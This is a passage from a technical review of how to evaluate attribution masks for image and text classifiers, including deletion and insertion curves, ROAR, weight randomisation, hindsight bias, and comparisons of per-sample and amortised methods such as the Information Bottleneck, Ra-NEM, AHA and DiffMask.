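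The two orders correspond to the deletion and preservation games, and redundant evidence shows why both are necessary. Suppose that tile A or tile B is enough on its own, while C and D don't matter. A map that ranks A first and B last gets a perfect lowest-first curve because A stays until the end. But its highest-first curve is equally flat because B stays until the end, so the score is zero. A map with A and B in the top two places scores 0.5. The test can therefore detect hindsight bias, but the score depends only on the order of the tiles, so a map that ranks A first still scores 0.5 if it gives B a tiny score just above those of C and D.

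### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion curves apply the same idea to pixels or small groups of pixels. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. Many papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area and call the result faithfulness.

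Restoring the top 30% of the pixels gives the same image as removing the bottom 70%. *READ* (2026) notes that insertion therefore repeats the test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, if both use the same replacement value.

The same map can score well on deletion and poorly on insertion. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) reports that, on ImageNet with VGG-16, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of all methods (0.039) but the worst insertion score (0.098, compared with 0.453 for Grad-CAM). Its maps tend to scatter high scores over isolated pixels. Removing these pixels probably disrupts the classifier while leaving the object visible, and restoring them alone reveals almost none of it. A good deletion score is therefore weak evidence without a good insertion score.

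### Sensitivity-n

Sensitivity-n tests the sizes of the scores rather than their order, which the curves test. It removes n randomly chosen pixels, adds up their attribution scores, and records how far the class score falls. After many draws, it computes the correlation between the summed attribution and the fall in class score. Schulz and colleagues drew 100 sets of pixels for each of 1,000 images and varied n from one pixel to 80% of the image.

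When single pixels were removed, all methods scored within the lowest tenth of the scale, too close together to compare. Removing 8 × 8 tiles instead raised the scores to about 0.3. Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square, with the same tile size, scored perfectly when few tiles were removed, because it rates each tile by the drop that removing that tile alone causes.

A high correlation means that the effects of removing features roughly add up as the map predicts. For some models, this isn't possible with any map. With redundant features like A and B, for example, no pair of scores can match both the effect of removing one feature and the effect of removing both.

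### Inputs unlike the training data

Greying out a tile removes the evidence in it but also produces an image unlike any photograph in the training data. If the probability drops, either change could be the cause. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value.

The results in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) show a similar reversal, although the paper describes the ranking as apparently stable. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, RISE beats Integrated Gradients whenever both curves use the same replacement value, by 0.266 to 0.138 with noise, 0.267 to 0.191 with zeros and 0.198 to 0.160 with blur. In the paper's main comparison, which uses blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, Integrated Gradients wins by 0.332 to 0.253.

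One reply is to use noise that matches the statistics of what it replaces, as the bottleneck does for each hidden feature. The match is approximate, and it helps only while the method fits the mask, because the degradation test still replaces parts of the image with constant tiles. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) also uses noise in the test, computed separately for each image. But a patch of noise with the right average colour still doesn't look like part of a photograph, and a classifier may respond to it as a texture.

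Learned replacement values, like the vectors in DiffMask, are trained to change the model's output as little as possible. The input may still be strange, but the strangeness has little effect on the output. A value learned for a single sentence can supply the answer itself, as DiffMask's did, and sharing the value across many examples prevents this. However, the effect may stay small only with masks like those used in training, so in a test that removes features in another pattern, the strangeness of the input could again change the output.

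*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) mentions generative inpainting, in which an image generator fills the gap with plausible content. This allows the original model to be tested on realistic inputs. But if the gap covers a dog's head, the generator may use the body to paint a new head. The probability then stays high because the image contains a head again.

### Retraining on masked inputs

The remaining reply is to test the mask with a model that has learned from masked inputs. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", does this in four steps:

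1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the dataset.
2. Remove the highest-scoring pixels from each image, for example the top 30%.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on images with a random 30% removed.

In ROAR, removing the pixels that a good map scores highest should reduce accuracy much more than removing random pixels. A companion test, KAR, keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, but it requires another full round of training for each attribution method and each percentage of pixels removed.

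ROAR also tests a retrained model, not the one that needs explaining. Like FastSHAP's second model, the retrained model can replace a missing feature with a copy that the original model ignores. Accuracy then doesn't fall, and a correct map gets the same score as a useless one.

Jethani and colleagues point out that a retrained model can also learn to predict the class from the shape of the mask. If a map outlines every dog exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, from which the new model can still recognise a dog. This makes the map look worse under ROAR, where a larger drop in accuracy gives a better score, and better under KAR, where higher accuracy does. EVAL-X avoids this problem, but it also relies on a second model.

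### Overlap with bounding boxes

One test compares the map with a box that people have drawn around the object, and it doesn't require masking anything. If the box contains n pixels, Schulz and colleagues take the map's n highest-scoring pixels and report the share inside the box. They used 11,849 ImageNet photographs whose boxes cover less than a third of the image. Random maps scored 0.167, which should match the average share of the image that the boxes cover.

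They also tried summing all the attribution inside the box, but a few extreme pixels can dominate that sum. Plain gradient maps ranked first on ResNet-50 by that measure.

High overlap shows that a map highlights the object, where people expect the evidence to be, but not that the classifier used that region. If a classifier recognises locomotives by their tracks, a faithful map scores badly, while a map of the locomotive scores well. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat overlap as a measure of plausibility, not faithfulness.

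Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map can score well just by highlighting the centre. *READ* includes a fixed central map among its controls as a baseline for other maps to beat. According to *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, papers on detecting AI-generated images typically show only a few example maps, so a reader cannot tell whether the maps are informative or just favour certain positions.

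### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. The weight-randomisation test checks this by replacing the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on until the whole network is random. At each stage it compares the new map with the original.

Schulz and colleagues ran this test on 200 images and measured the structural similarity of the maps, which is 1 for identical images. For their bottlenecks, randomising only the last layer lowered the average similarity by about 0.4. Two older methods, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, produced similar maps even after much of the network had been randomised, so those maps can't depend much on what the network learned.

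The Per-Sample Bottleneck fits a new mask to the altered network, so the result shows that its map depends on the last layer, but not that either map is right. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would easily pass the test. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient.

The result for the Readout Bottleneck is not very informative, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not retrain its explainer network. That network's inputs include the class scores, and randomising the last layer scrambles them. These unfamiliar inputs could easily change the map without making it a good explanation of the altered classifier.

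This problem affects trained explainers generally. Dabkowski and Gal's masking network takes only the photograph and the requested class as input, so without retraining it would return the same map however the classifier changed. It would therefore fail the test even if its maps explained the original classifier perfectly. An explainer that also takes input from the model's hidden layers is likely to pass whether or not its new maps are good. A meaningful version of the test would retrain the explainer at each stage.

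The same question arises in practice whenever someone updates a model, because an explainer trained on the old version may keep producing convincing maps that no longer fit the new one. Before relying on these maps, one could remove the marked regions from a few hundred images and check whether the new model responds as predicted.

### Optimising the test score

A method can do well on a test simply because its developers optimised it for that test. Schulz and colleagues did this to a small extent by choosing the Per-Sample Bottleneck's settings based on its degradation score. Other methods optimise the score directly, and Zhang and McMillan built one to test the effect of doing so.

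One method searches for five nested masks per image, which keep 10% to 90% of the pixels, maximises the class score under each, and averages the masks to produce the map. On ImageNet, it reached an insertion score of 0.729 for VGG-16 and 0.849 for ResNet-50, while the best scores among the existing methods tested were 0.487 and 0.566.

They then checked whether the classifier reached its answer in the usual way. For each original image, they switched off channels near the end of the network, starting with the most important, until the probability of the class had halved. They measured insertion again with those channels off. The optimised maps kept about 80% of their score, while the existing methods they compared kept 36% to 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect on any method's score. With the optimised masks, the network evidently reached the same answer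 through different channels from those it relied on for the original image.

These masks also had worse deletion scores on ImageNet than all existing methods. When Zhang and McMillan replaced the photograph with a black image, the optimisation still produced patterns that the convolutional networks assigned to the requested class in more than 92% of cases.

The proposed remedy blocks any update that would push a hidden activation further from its value on the original image. With the strictest version, the share of the insertion score that survived fell to 36% for VGG-16 and 42% for ResNet-50, similar to the share for ordinary methods. The insertion scores themselves fell to 0.512 and 0.590, still slightly above those of the best existing method. The channel test also has limits, since it ranks methods but doesn't establish how much deviation is acceptable, and a version for transformers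 didn't separate the unconstrained method from two established ones.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer network to optimise the curves by minimising the deletion area minus the insertion area. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so during training they use a soft version in which each region can partly occupy several ranks. They rank grid cells instead of single pixels, and vary the grid's size and position, to prevent the explainer from exploiting tiny patterns.

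For a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, this method scored 0.473 on insertion minus deletion in one pass and 0.527 after three optimisation steps refined the map for each image. The best competitor, TIS, which removes subsets of the transformer's tokens, scored 0.496. But TIS did better on a measure that training had not used, the average drop in the class score after multiplying the image by the map. Its drop was 11.2%, compared with 12.5% for the refined maps and 15.9% for the single-pass maps. For a transformer with 32-pixel patches, however, the refined maps had the smallest drop.

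### Ranking pixels with Neural Explanation Masks

In October 2026, Møller and colleagues extended Neural Explanation Masks (NEM), an amortised method, in a similar way. NEM treats the fixed model as the first half of a U-Net and trains a decoder as the second half. The decoder uses the model's hidden layers to produce a mask at the image's resolution. Earlier versions applied this soft mask directly and needed a weight to balance its size against its accuracy. They separated important pixels from unimportant ones but did not reliably rank pixels by importance.

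The new version, Ra-NEM, learns a ranking. For each training image, it does the following:

1. Run the image through the fixed model and let the decoder give every pixel a score.
2. Add random noise to the scores and keep the k highest pixels, with k drawn at random from 1 to 50,176.
3. Replace all other pixels with zeros, blur or noise, chosen at random for each batch.
4. Adjust the decoder to raise the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full image.

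Because every k is equally likely, the average probability in step 4 is the area under the insertion curve, apart from the added noise. No size penalty is needed. The masks contain only zeros and ones, which gives them no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 around the k-th highest score.

Ra-NEM uses six values of k per image. Under the paper's bound, estimating the area for one image to within 0.1 with 95% confidence could take about 185 values. Rough estimates can be good enough for training because their errors average out over many images.

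Møller and colleagues' deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, which is insertion in reverse, so training never tests whether removing the top pixels makes the prediction fail. With the redundant tiles from earlier, training would therefore not favour ranking B above C and D once A was at the top. Møller and colleagues nevertheless present this as optimising both curves, on the grounds that insertion and deletion are equivalent. Schinagl and colleagues did train on the usual deletion curve in April 2026, although Møller and colleagues write that they know of no earlier method that optimises the curves directly.

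They trained each decoder on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others. These are the scores for insertion minus deletion:

| Model | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | Earlier NEM, 0.440 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | Integrated Gradients, 0.456 |
| VGG-16 | 0.395 | RISE, 0.532 |

The paper's text gives the lead on ConvNeXt as 0.095, but its table gives 0.028. The leads on ResNet-50 and the vision transformer did not meet the paper's threshold for statistical significance. Five further training runs for ResNet-50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, so the published 0.607 came from a slightly lucky run. These are modest wins for a method trained on essentially this score, and it came only fifth on VGG-16.

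Ra-NEM also passed a weight-randomisation test, with an average rank correlation of 0.05 between its maps before and after randomisation. Møller and colleagues conclude that the maps depend on how the model works, which they find unsurprising because the decoder sees only the model's hidden layers. But for the same reason, an explainer that was not retrained would probably pass anyway.

A more convincing test measures how much of the image has to be replaced with zeros before the predicted class changes. For ResNet-50 this took 16.8% of the image with Ra-NEM and 24.2% with RISE, and for ConvNeXt it took 21.2% and 43.8%. Training rewarded Ra-NEM only for preserving the prediction, so its success at changing it is partly independent evidence, though not fully, because zeros were also one of the replacement values in training.

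Even if a method was trained to achieve a high insertion score, a high score on new images shows that the top-ranked pixels are enough for this model to give its answer when the chosen replacement value fills the rest. If another method needs twice as many pixels to reach the same probability, its mask is not the smallest sufficient one. But the score cannot show that the model relied on those pixels in the full image, or that the method is more faithful than one that never trained on the score. Comparing their faithfulness requires tests that training did not reward, such as FunnyBirds or the channel test by Zhang and McMillan.

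## Per-sample and amortised masks compared

Comparisons between per-sample and amortised methods are hard to interpret because the methods usually differ in more than how they obtain the mask. They may also differ in whether the mask depends on the requested class or on the model's later layers, and in whether the masked input is scored by the fixed model or by a second one trained for the purpose.

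The table sorts the main methods by these differences. It includes Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), the explainer that Schinagl and colleagues trained to rank image regions.

| Method | Source of the mask | What the mask can depend on | Judge of the masked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks by Fong and Vedaldi | Search | Image, chosen class, final output | Fixed model |
| Per-Sample Bottleneck | Search | Image, chosen class, final output | Fixed model |
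| Dabkowski and Gal's network | Prediction | Image, requested class | Fixed model |
| Readout Bottleneck | Prediction | Hidden layers, class scores | Fixed model |
| DiffMask | Prediction | Hidden states up to a chosen layer | Fixed model |
| Ra-NEM | Prediction | Hidden layers | Fixed model |
| AHA | Prediction, then optional search | Image, requested class | Fixed model |
| L2X, INVASE, VIBI | Prediction | Whole input | Model trained with the explainer |
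| REAL-X | Prediction | Whole input | Model trained on random masks |

Fitting a mask to a single example always depends on the network's final output, because each step follows the gradient of that output. A trained explainer can predict a mask without the final output, as DiffMask does, but the Readout Bottleneck also takes the class scores as input.

Which model predicts from the masked input is a separate choice from whether masks are per-sample or amortised. Label encoding, for example, comes from training the predictor together with the explainer. L2X and DiffMask are both amortised, but only L2X has a predictor that can learn to infer the label from the mask itself.

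### The 2020 benchmark

Schulz and colleagues tested both their bottlenecks on the same two classifiers, with β = 10/k. Higher values are better in every row. Grad-CAM is a useful reference because it needs neither a search nor training.

| | Per-Sample Bottleneck | Readout Bottleneck | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation with 8 × 8 tiles, ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Degradation with 8 × 8 tiles, VGG-16 | 0.582 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
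| Overlap with object boxes, ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.484 | 0.465 |
| Overlap with object boxes, VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

The per-sample search had the best result in every row of the table. The Readout Bottleneck did no better than Grad-CAM on the degradation test, even after at least ten passes through the ImageNet training set.

Part of the gap comes from the class label, which only the search receives. At β = 0.01/k, where there is almost no pressure to hide anything, the masked ResNet-50 classified 100% of images correctly with searched masks. With predicted masks it classified 76.1% correctly, about the same as without a mask.

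But the label probably doesn't explain the whole difference in box overlap. Suppose the label matters only for the 24% of images that ResNet-50 gets wrong, and that the predicted maps for those images are no better than random maps, which score 0.167. The average overlap would then fall from 0.620 to about 0.51, which is still above the Readout Bottleneck's 0.484. This assumption is pessimistic, because a map for the wrong breed of dog would usually still cover the dog.

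The readout network is also small. Its 1 × 1 convolutions can't compare two regions directly, so it depends on comparisons already present in the classifier's activations. Its bottleneck also sits at an earlier layer, and Zhang and colleagues found that maps get worse as the bottleneck moves towards the input.

Insufficient training is another possible cause, since it lowered the scores of a later method, Ra-NEM. Møller and colleagues varied the number of masks that Ra-NEM tries per training image when explaining a ResNet-50. Its score for insertion minus deletion was 0.520 with one mask, 0.560 with two, 0.596 with four and 0.617 with eight, while the training time rose from 252 to 967 seconds. The Per-Sample Bottleneck scored 0.531 on the same test, so the training budget alone determined whether Ra-NEM scored above or below it.

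### Newer comparisons

The Ra-NEM experiments include two predicted and two searched masks. NEMt is the earlier version of Neural Explanation Masks. The smooth mask is the fixed-area mask of Fong and colleagues, set to 10% of the image. These are the scores for insertion minus deletion:

| | Ra-NEM (predicted) | NEMt (predicted) | Per-Sample Bottleneck (searched) | Smooth mask (searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
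| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.505 | 0.531 | 0.436 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 | 0.311 | 0.251 |
| VGG-16 | 0.395 | 0.304 | 0.522 | 0.474 |

On ConvNeXt, both predicted masks beat both searched masks, but on VGG-16 the order reverses. The model being explained seems to matter at least as much as the choice between search and prediction.

The objectives also differ. Ra-NEM was trained on an objective close to the score in the table, while the bottleneck minimises bits. NEMt and the smooth mask are optimised to find a sufficient set of pixels and don't rank the pixels within it, which puts them at a disadvantage in this comparison. Møller and colleagues left the bottleneck out of their transformer test because they found no version for transformers, although Hong and colleagues had applied it to ten transformers in 2025.

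Small changes to the image disturbed Ra-NEM's maps and the bottleneck's about equally, though a searched mask might be expected to change more than a predicted one. Over the three networks that both methods explained, Ra-NEM averaged 0.184 and the bottleneck 0.189 on the paper's measure, where lower is better. Ra-NEM's overall average is 0.152 because it includes the transformer, where its maps were especially stable.

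A comparison within AHA controls for much more, because it keeps the image, objective, network and class the same. Schinagl and colleagues used the explainer to predict a map, then improved that map with three gradient steps. The insertion-minus-deletion score rose by 0.054 for the vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, 0.064 for the one with 32-pixel patches and 0.033 for ConvNeXt. These figures are lower limits on the gap between predicted and optimised maps, because further steps still brought small gains.

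The gradient steps change only the explainer's weights, so the same network can produce the better maps, but not with the weights that training found for all images together. This fits Møller and colleagues' suggestion that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it relies on prediction alone.

Searching for a mask for each image can give worse results than predicting one if the searched masks are too coarse. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA) searches for the best order of patches in each image and optimises the same two curves as AHA. It takes 13.6 seconds per map and scored 0.456 on the transformer with 16-pixel patches, while AHA scored 0.473 in 0.016 seconds. AHA ranks single pixels and builds on DINOv3, so it can follow an object's outline where MDA has to include or exclude a whole patch. MDA was slightly better (0.497 against 0.471) on a measure that also accounts for the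 size of the scores.

### More 8s than 1s

None of these scores shows whether a map includes everything the model used. To test this, De Cao and colleagues trained a small model to decide whether one digit occurs more often than another in a sequence, a task with a known answer.

A model is asked whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. For 8 1 8 3 8 1, the answer is yes, because it has three 8s and two 1s. An exact search for the smallest sufficient mask keeps a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s also gives yes. But the model answers more than 99% of the test sequences correctly, which it could not do without counting both digits.

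This is hindsight bias. Once the answer is known, the search can drop the 1s and the other 8s, but the model had to process them to reach that answer. The single 8 is enough evidence for "yes", but it is a wrong account of what the model did.

The model's first layer combines each digit with the question and gives it a hidden state of only two numbers. When De Cao and colleagues plotted these states, a straight line separated the digits in the question from all others, so the first layer picks out the relevant digits and the recurrent layer after it counts them. A correct map of the hidden states therefore gives every 8 and every 1 the same score and everything else zero.

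They measured each method's distance from this map with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. It is zero for identical distributions and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

| Method | Distance from the correct map (nats) |
|---|---|
| Exact search | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 |
| Noise for each word (Guan and colleagues) | 0.24 |
| Noise bottleneck | 0.18 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

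For scale, putting the whole score on one of two relevant digits gives a distance of 0.22, and putting it on one of three gives 0.32. So the bottleneck was closer to the truth than exact search but still scored some of the relevant digits too low. The paper doesn't specify which of the two bottlenecks it used here, but it was presumably the Per-Sample Bottleneck, which it names in a later experiment.

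DiffMask scores perfectly because the task suits it well. Each state has only two numbers, and a straight line separates the relevant digits from the irrelevant ones, so a small classifier can easily learn what to keep. The relevant information in a large language model may be much harder to identify.

The same bias appears in question answering. In the example about where the Broncos practised, exact search discarded the question and kept little more than the answer, which the model still returned when given only those words. The Per-Sample Bottleneck also gave most of its score to words that support the answer or indicate the type of question. DiffMask kept the question, the word "practice" in both sentences and the names of the other candidate places.

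When the language model answered wrongly, DiffMask kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the correct answer was still a candidate in the model's computation. A search that only has to preserve the wrong answer would probably drop those words, so someone investigating the error would miss this sign that the correct answer was a candidate.

### Shared weights or limited information

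Unlike a per-example search, DiffMask shares one set of weights across all examples and limits the information the mask can depend on. Either difference could explain why it avoids hindsight bias.

Experiments that switch off amortisation don't separate them. When De Cao and colleagues fitted DiffMask's mask to each example separately, the results resembled those of exact search. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) reports the same for GraphMask, a method for networks that pass messages along the edges of a graph. In GraphMask, a small shared network predicts a mask entry for each edge at each layer from the hidden states of the two nodes the edge joins. In a test where black and blue edges both mattered, this amortised version credited exactly those edges, while the version fitted to each example kept only one black edge.

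But a mask fitted to one example has a free parameter for each edge or word, and fitting sets these parameters using the final output. Switching off amortisation therefore removes both the shared weights and the limit on information.

We can separate them with the counting task. In the first layer, a digit's state depends only on the digit and the question, so all three 8s in the sequence 8 1 8 3 8 1 have identical states. The smallest masks that preserve the answer for this sequence are as follows.

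| | Mask depends on the digit and the question | Mask also depends on later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to this sequence | The 8s | One 8 |
| Shared across all sequences | The 8s and the 1s | One 8 |

Limiting the information makes the mask treat all the 8s alike, but a mask fitted to this sequence alone can still drop the 1s because the answer here is yes. A rule shared across sequences has to keep both digits, because dropping the 1s would fail on sequences where the 1s are more common.

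Sharing weights alone doesn't help either. An explainer that reads the later layers can find the final answer and the running count at each position. It can then follow the rule "if the answer is yes, keep the first 8 and drop the rest", which works for every sequence with that answer. The explainer gives the correct map only when its weights are shared and its information is limited.

De Cao and colleagues make this objection to the Readout Bottleneck based on its design. They name only the Per-Sample Bottleneck in their experiments, so nobody seems to have measured how strong the bias is. Explainers that take the requested class as input, such as AHA and Dabkowski and Gal's network, are open to the same objection whenever the user requests the class that the model predicted.

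DiffMask's results confirm that the available information matters when the weights are shared. When its mask depended only on the digits' embeddings, every digit in the sequence got the same score, because an embedding doesn't show which digits the question is about. When the mask had access to the first layer's states, only the digits in the question kept their scores. In question answering, once the mask could depend on the higher layers, it removed more than 95% of the words and nearly always kept the answer. DiffMask's rule that a dropped word can't return doesn't explain such a large reduction, because it only ensures that the number of words kept never grows with depth.

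Limiting the information is therefore a matter of degree. The map is uniform and uninformative when there is too little information, but DiffMask, too, has hindsight when it can access every layer.

### When training pays for itself

An amortised method saves time only after enough maps to repay its training:

break-even number of maps = training time / (search time per map − prediction time per map).

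For the transformer with 16-pixel patches, training AHA took about 4.5 hours, or 16,200 seconds. MDA takes 13.645 seconds per map and AHA 0.016, so AHA is faster overall beyond about 1,190 maps (16,200 / 13.629). Schinagl and colleagues make the same calculation for two faster methods, TIS and ViT-CX, which measure how the transformer's output depends on its patches.

| Compared with | Seconds per map | Break-even for AHA | Break-even for AHA with three refinement steps |
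|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.645 | 1,190 | 1,240 |
| TIS | 1.167 | 14,070 | 26,130 |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 19,190 | 51,760 |

These figures are based on elapsed time, but training used four graphics cards, while the times per map are for one. Adding up the time on all four cards raises the break-even points for unrefined maps to about 4,800, 56,000 and 77,000. Halving the number of masks per training image cuts training to about two hours, with a small loss of quality.

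The Per-Sample Bottleneck is much harder to beat on compute time because its search is already so fast. Hong and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per map on a transformer of the same size. Compared with that, AHA would make up for its training time only after some 370,000 maps, or about 1.5 million if the time on all four cards is counted. These estimates are rough because the hardware differed.

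The Readout Bottleneck has the same problem. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and the network masks each one once per pass, so 10 to 20 passes take 13 to 26 million masked evaluations. A per-sample map takes 100 evaluations. Training therefore takes about as much computation as fitting 130,000 to 260,000 per-sample maps, and the trained network's maps are worse.

Training can also be quick. Ra-NEM learned from only 10,000 images, which took 700 seconds for ResNet-50. It then produces a map in 0.003 seconds, compared with 0.117 for the Per-Sample Bottleneck and 9.235 for RISE on the same graphics card. The time saved makes up for the training time after about 6,100 maps compared with the bottleneck and 76 compared with RISE.

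Each break-even point applies to only one version of a model. A team that replaces its model every month and explains 1,000 images in between would never recover AHA's training time, even compared with MDA. AHA also takes more total time than LeGrad, a gradient-based method that needs 0.006 seconds per map and no training, however many maps are produced. AHA is more accurate than LeGrad, though, scoring 0.473 against 0.400 on insertion minus deletion.

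Total computation matters less when each map must be ready by a deadline. Video at 25 frames per second leaves 0.04 seconds per frame. On the hardware used in the tests, AHA predicts a map within that time, but the Per-Sample Bottleneck takes 0.060 seconds.

### Refining a predicted map

AHA's optional refinement combines both variants:

1. Predict a map and compute soft versions of the deletion and insertion curves from it.
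2. Run the masked images through the fixed model and backpropagate the score into the explainer.
3. Update the explainer's decoder, and repeat these steps a few times.
4. Predict the final map with the updated weights.

Three updates improved the deletion score from 0.138 to 0.121 and the insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649. Most of the gain came from the first few steps, presumably because the predicted mask is already a good starting point.

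Each refinement update tests many masks. If refinement uses as many points on each curve as training does, one update takes 16 masked images for deletion and 16 for insertion. Three updates then take 96, close to the 100 evaluations of a Per-Sample Bottleneck. They raise the time per map from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds, which is too slow for live video.

Refinement matters most when the model or the input differs from those used in training. To test this, Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on images in which a small white circle accompanied every pair of sunglasses. The copy then recognised 100% of the sunglasses images that contained the circle. They explained the copy's predictions with the AHA explainer trained for the original model, which had not been trained on the circles.

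The predicted map highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. Over five refinement steps, the highlighting moved to the white circle, the shortcut the new model had learned. The evidence is a set of example pictures, so we don't know how often refinement would find such a shortcut. But the unrefined map could be expected to fail, because AHA's explainer, like Dabkowski and Gal's network, receives only the image and the class.

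It is unclear how specific AHA's maps are to the model they explain. In another experiment, on correctly classified images, an explainer trained for the transformer with 32-pixel patches was applied to the one with 16-pixel patches. It scored 0.650 without any information about the second model, which is 91% of the 0.715 scored by that model's own explainer. With refinement, the transferred explainer reached 0.739. MDA's maps kept only 76% of their score when moved between the same two models.

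Schinagl and colleagues present this as robust transfer, which reduces the need for retraining. The result also suggests that much of AHA's score comes from finding the object, which both models use when they are right. MDA's larger drop could mean that its maps capture more of what is specific to one model, or that they exploit that model's quirks. Testing both methods on models with known, different shortcuts would help decide between these explanations.

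### Which variant to use

For a few dozen or a few hundred images, a per-sample search is usually the better choice. Schulz and colleagues recommend their per-sample search over the Readout Bottleneck because it performs better and requires only the mean and variance of the activations. A per-sample search also tests the current model on the actual image, so it is better suited to investigating a suspected shortcut, a recent update or an unusual input. At this scale, it is also practical to repeat the search with several random seeds and add a deletion search.

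Predicting masks makes sense when the model is stable and users need tens of thousands of explanations or need each one immediately. The inputs should resemble the training data, and someone should keep checking that they do. One way is to fit masks individually to a small random sample of images each week and compare their scores with those of the predicted masks. If the gap grows, the explainer needs retraining. Refinement can be kept for the cases that a person will examine.

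DiffMask is the better tool for learning what the model had to process before it reached its answer. Speed is the wrong criterion for this purpose, since both a search and an explainer with access to the final output can return the single 8. DiffMask does require training a classifier for every layer and reading a series of maps, where the other methods give one.
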